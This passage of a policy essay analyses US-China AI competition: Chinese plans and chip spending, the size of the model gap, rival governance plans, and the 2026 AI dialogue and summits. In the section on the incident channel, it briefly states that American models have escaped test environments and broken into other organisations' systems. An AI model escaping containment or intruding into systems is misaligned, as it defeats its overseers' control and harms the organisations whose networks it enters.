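Since then, China's leaders have increasingly stressed applications. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told the party's leaders to face up to the gaps in Chinese AI, master advanced chips and basic software, and keep AI development directed at practical uses. In August, a month after the White House published its plan, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy. It sets a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" for AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but does not explain how this would be measured. In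 October, the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called on China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications.

That is certainly the language of a race, but for adoption, which is only one of the American plan's three measures of winning.

AGI gets much less official attention. In April 2023 the Politburo asked officials to take its development seriously, using a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Beijing's city government published measures to support it a month later. "AI Plus" sets no target for AGI. But the American plan doesn't mention AGI either, though several people behind the plan expected it, so leaving AGI out of a government document is weak evidence of what the government believes.

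### What it funds, and what its companies build

The Chinese state has put more money into chips than into models. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. Cities such as Shenzhen also give companies vouchers towards their computing bills. Nobody outside the government knows how much the armed forces spend, but the publicly known sums don't look like a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, about half what Amazon planned to spend in 2025.

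China's lead is clearest in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese companies installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times as many as American companies did. Many of these robots use little AI, but it is easier to add AI to a factory that already has robots and the engineers to run them.

The leading laboratories have other ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in interviews in 2023 that his company's aim was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's first goal in February 2025, and that September he described it as a step toward superintelligence. Moonshot has built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than a cheap assistant for factory managers would need.

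Chinese AI companies mostly sell models that are cheap, open and slightly behind the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their choice of "other axes of progress" both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policies. If a chip shortage is holding the companies back, they will compete for the frontier as soon as they have enough chips, but if they and the government simply care more about applications, extra chips will mostly go into serving customers.

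The shortage is probably the better explanation for the laboratories, since Liang himself named the chip bans as his main problem. It is less convincing for the government, which spent much of 2025 and 2026 turning away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to get it would dominate all the others, would be unlikely to refuse chips to protect its own chipmakers. Officials may have refused them knowing that their companies could rent the chips abroad, but the refusals still suggest that Beijing is planning for a contest lasting decades.

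### How far behind?

In 2026 CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were about six to eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combined a different set of benchmarks and calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

Seven months sounds like very little, but models improve quickly. In CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more on a scale where 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore higher by a factor of

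*10^(460/400) ≈ 14*

By the same formula, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. If progress speeds up, a constant seven-month gap will mean a larger difference in ability each year. Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead, because developers sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In hacking, though, GLM-5.3 lags Mythos Preview by about five months, which suggests a shorter gap than average.

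The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch researchers counted the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China about 15 per cent. The count covered only a tenth to a fifth of all the machines, and Chinese owners have good reasons to conceal theirs. It also classified machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Chris McGuire's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that the gap in domestic chip production has since widened. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

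If these figures are roughly right, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China but a lead of well under a year. That supports Arbel and Tokson's argument that knowledge about AI leaks out, and it makes a permanent American lead in models alone look unlikely. The extra computing power isn't necessarily wasted, because companies also need it to serve customers.

### Two plans in one week

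On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. China published its 13-point Action Plan on Global Governance of AI the same day.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
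|---|---|---|
| Audience | US federal agencies | Governments, companies and international bodies |
| Stated aim | American dominance in AI | AI as an international "public good" |
| Open models | American ones could become world standards | Developers should share them across borders |
| International rules | Like-minded countries should resist burdensome ones | The United Nations should have the central role |
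| Safety | Test models, mainly for threats to national security | Share risk assessments, testing methods and warnings |
| Poorer countries | Possible buyers of American technology | Recipients of infrastructure and training |

The contrast is partly due to the plans being different kinds of document. The White House was instructing its own agencies, while Beijing was addressing the world, and most governments sound more generous when they do that. "AI Plus" is a closer equivalent of the American plan. The two July plans, neither of which has legal force, also recommend many of the same things, including more data centres, better data, wider use of AI by governments, and research into making models safe and understandable.

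China has kept up its diplomatic effort. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards at the conference.

### The contest over international bodies

The American plan addresses this subject on page 20, under "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House complains that too many international efforts on AI have promoted burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that don't match American values, or standards shaped by Chinese companies. It recommends only that the State and Commerce departments use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for innovation and American values, and to "counter authoritarian influence".

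Only one of the three complaints is about China. The bodies the White House lists include the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and China belongs to neither. Much of the section is about a dispute with allies over regulation, though the heading presents it as part of the contest with Beijing.

The complaint about Chinese companies has some basis. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that firms including ZTE and Dahua were writing proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they can't afford to write their own. A company whose design becomes part of the standard already has a product that complies. This is a clear case of the plan's second step, in which the leading country sets the standards, but these companies gained influence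 by drafting proposals and didn't need the largest ecosystem to do so.

The remedy should be to send more American engineers and diplomats, but the administration has often preferred not to take part. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI, which China supported. There is a coherent case for refusing to take part in global regulation, but refusing does little to reduce Chinese influence over what other countries agree to.

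### Cooperation in words and in conduct

Chinese companies share their models, which fits Beijing's talk of a public good, but they also gain customers and free improvements by doing so, and these benefits alone could explain the practice. The release of GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with Xi's repeated demand that AI stay under human control, because the model is skilled at hacking and no Chinese authority prevented its release.

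Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were stealing advanced American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation comes from a rival government, though the House committees made similar claims about fraudulent accounts. China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, which also cut supplies to other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government warns against AI becoming an exclusive game, but it was willing to use other countries' dependence on its minerals as leverage, much as Washington does with chips.

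At a February 2026 conference in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed principles for its responsible use. Neither China nor the United States signed.

Still, Beijing's concern about safety also shows in its domestic rules. Besides the security assessments for chatbots, China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules are largely about controlling information, but they are binding, and the United States has no federal equivalent. China has not accepted any limit on building the most capable systems, and no American proposal has yet included one.

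### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans were describing a race with China to superintelligence before there was good evidence that China's government had entered one. He worries that people's belief in the race may make it real.

This could happen without anybody lying. Neither government can see the other's intentions, so each has to judge by speeches, budgets and export controls. Suppose that Washington, as a precaution, announces that it must dominate AI and cuts off China's supply of chips. A cautious official in Beijing will assume the worst and spend heavily on a domestic chip industry. Officials in Washington then see the spending and take it as proof that they were right.

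Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if there is no race, because people who think they are in one are less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety. Such talk can lead to proposals like the one a congressional commission on China made in November 2024, for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Critics noted that the commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

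The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. By then the United States was already expanding its own force, which included 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union built more missiles until it reached parity.

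Hawks can reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, just as the Soviet Union was a real adversary even when it had few missiles. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and adopted its goal of AI leadership in 2017, years before the American chip controls of October 2022. On this view, a president who stopped using the word "race" would not change China's behavior and might leave Americans less prepared.

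The dates support part of each argument. China already wanted its own chips, but American policy gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, which few had wanted to do while they could freely buy Nvidia's. Liang was pursuing AGI before most of the American speeches about a race, so "fiction" is too strong a word for what the laboratories are doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger when applied to China's government, which still directs its money and targets mainly at applications.

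Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, state media and other commentators in China attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If people on each side see an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, both governments will find it harder to make one.

### The September summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump revived the subject of AI when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought his visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels for dialogue were promising.

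Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. By then the two sides had held one AI session, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That is why both governments referred to the "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue.

The U.S. and Chinese announcements are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says that the countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange will occur "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"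 and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents involving AI.

The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese officials kept calling it AI, and the state news agency Xinhua used only that term in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

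Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

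These details matter because a warning can disadvantage the country that gives it, so without a clear duty to report, each side will be tempted to keep quiet. American models have already escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. If one got into a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt warning could help the hospital and stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the US government. But the warning would also reveal to Beijing what the model can do and that its developer had lost control of it.

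At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Beijing, meanwhile, described the dialogue as an "important pathway", in the words of The Express Tribune's headline (2026).

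### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to advance at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He said the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. That would have been a substantial step, because CAISI and the National Security Agency had been developing testing methods, partly in secret.

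There is no public sign that this exchange took place. By early December, neither government had announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any result from one. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour on 19 November. Officials may count that as the exchange, and they may also have met privately.

The leaders' accounts of their conversation only partly overlap. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them. The same day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed global regulation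 that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

Bessent made the most definite claim a day later, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this, though his account is consistent with what Xi said about human control. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because an officer who spends a few seconds approving a model's list of targets is "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement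 would work.

### A hotline, but no arms control

Some people compared the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it is still only an intention by the standards of what the United States and the Soviet Union agreed. Their hotline, a teleprinter link, opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement that created it specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link. In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that could cause a nuclear explosion and a risk of war.

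The Cold War continued after both of those agreements, and both governments kept building missiles. Even the first treaty to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but let each side put more warheads on them, which both did. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, which is why rivalry can give countries good reasons to cooperate on accidents.

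Discussing the AI talks, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his colleagues had tightened the limits on China's access to chips. The talks are therefore consistent with the plan's argument about the race. The White House never claimed in the plan that the United States and China have no common interests.

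The 2026 talks are harder to reconcile with the version of the race argument that politicians use against regulation, which assumes that America can't slow down because China won't. If Beijing will negotiate over AI in warfare, it might also negotiate over the training or release of dangerous models, and then America would not have to show restraint alone. Nobody has tested this so far, because no current proposal would slow either country down. An agreement that did would need far better verification than the 1972 treaty, which relied on satellites to count missile silos, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its owner is training.

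### How the three groups saw the talks

The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative assessment of the May summit, found strategic competition unchanged and expected future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Hawks could view the later summits the same way, and they can support talks on those terms as long as the chip controls stay. They would have more reason to worry if China gained more from the meetings than the US did. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from three summits while Xi had improved his global standing.

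Accelerationists had little to object to, since the talks created no rules for companies. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump argued against global regulation in terms close to their own.

The talks gave safety advocates little, though they had the most to gain. The dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss loss of control, which the plan never mentions, and the incident channel could be useful if they finish building it. But the talks do not address the race that Oliver Habryka had wanted American diplomats to prevent. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI poses a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

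Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the September agreements on regular contact between officials seemed to be an effort to make the two leaders' good relations "more durable and institutionalized". For now, much depends on the leaders themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
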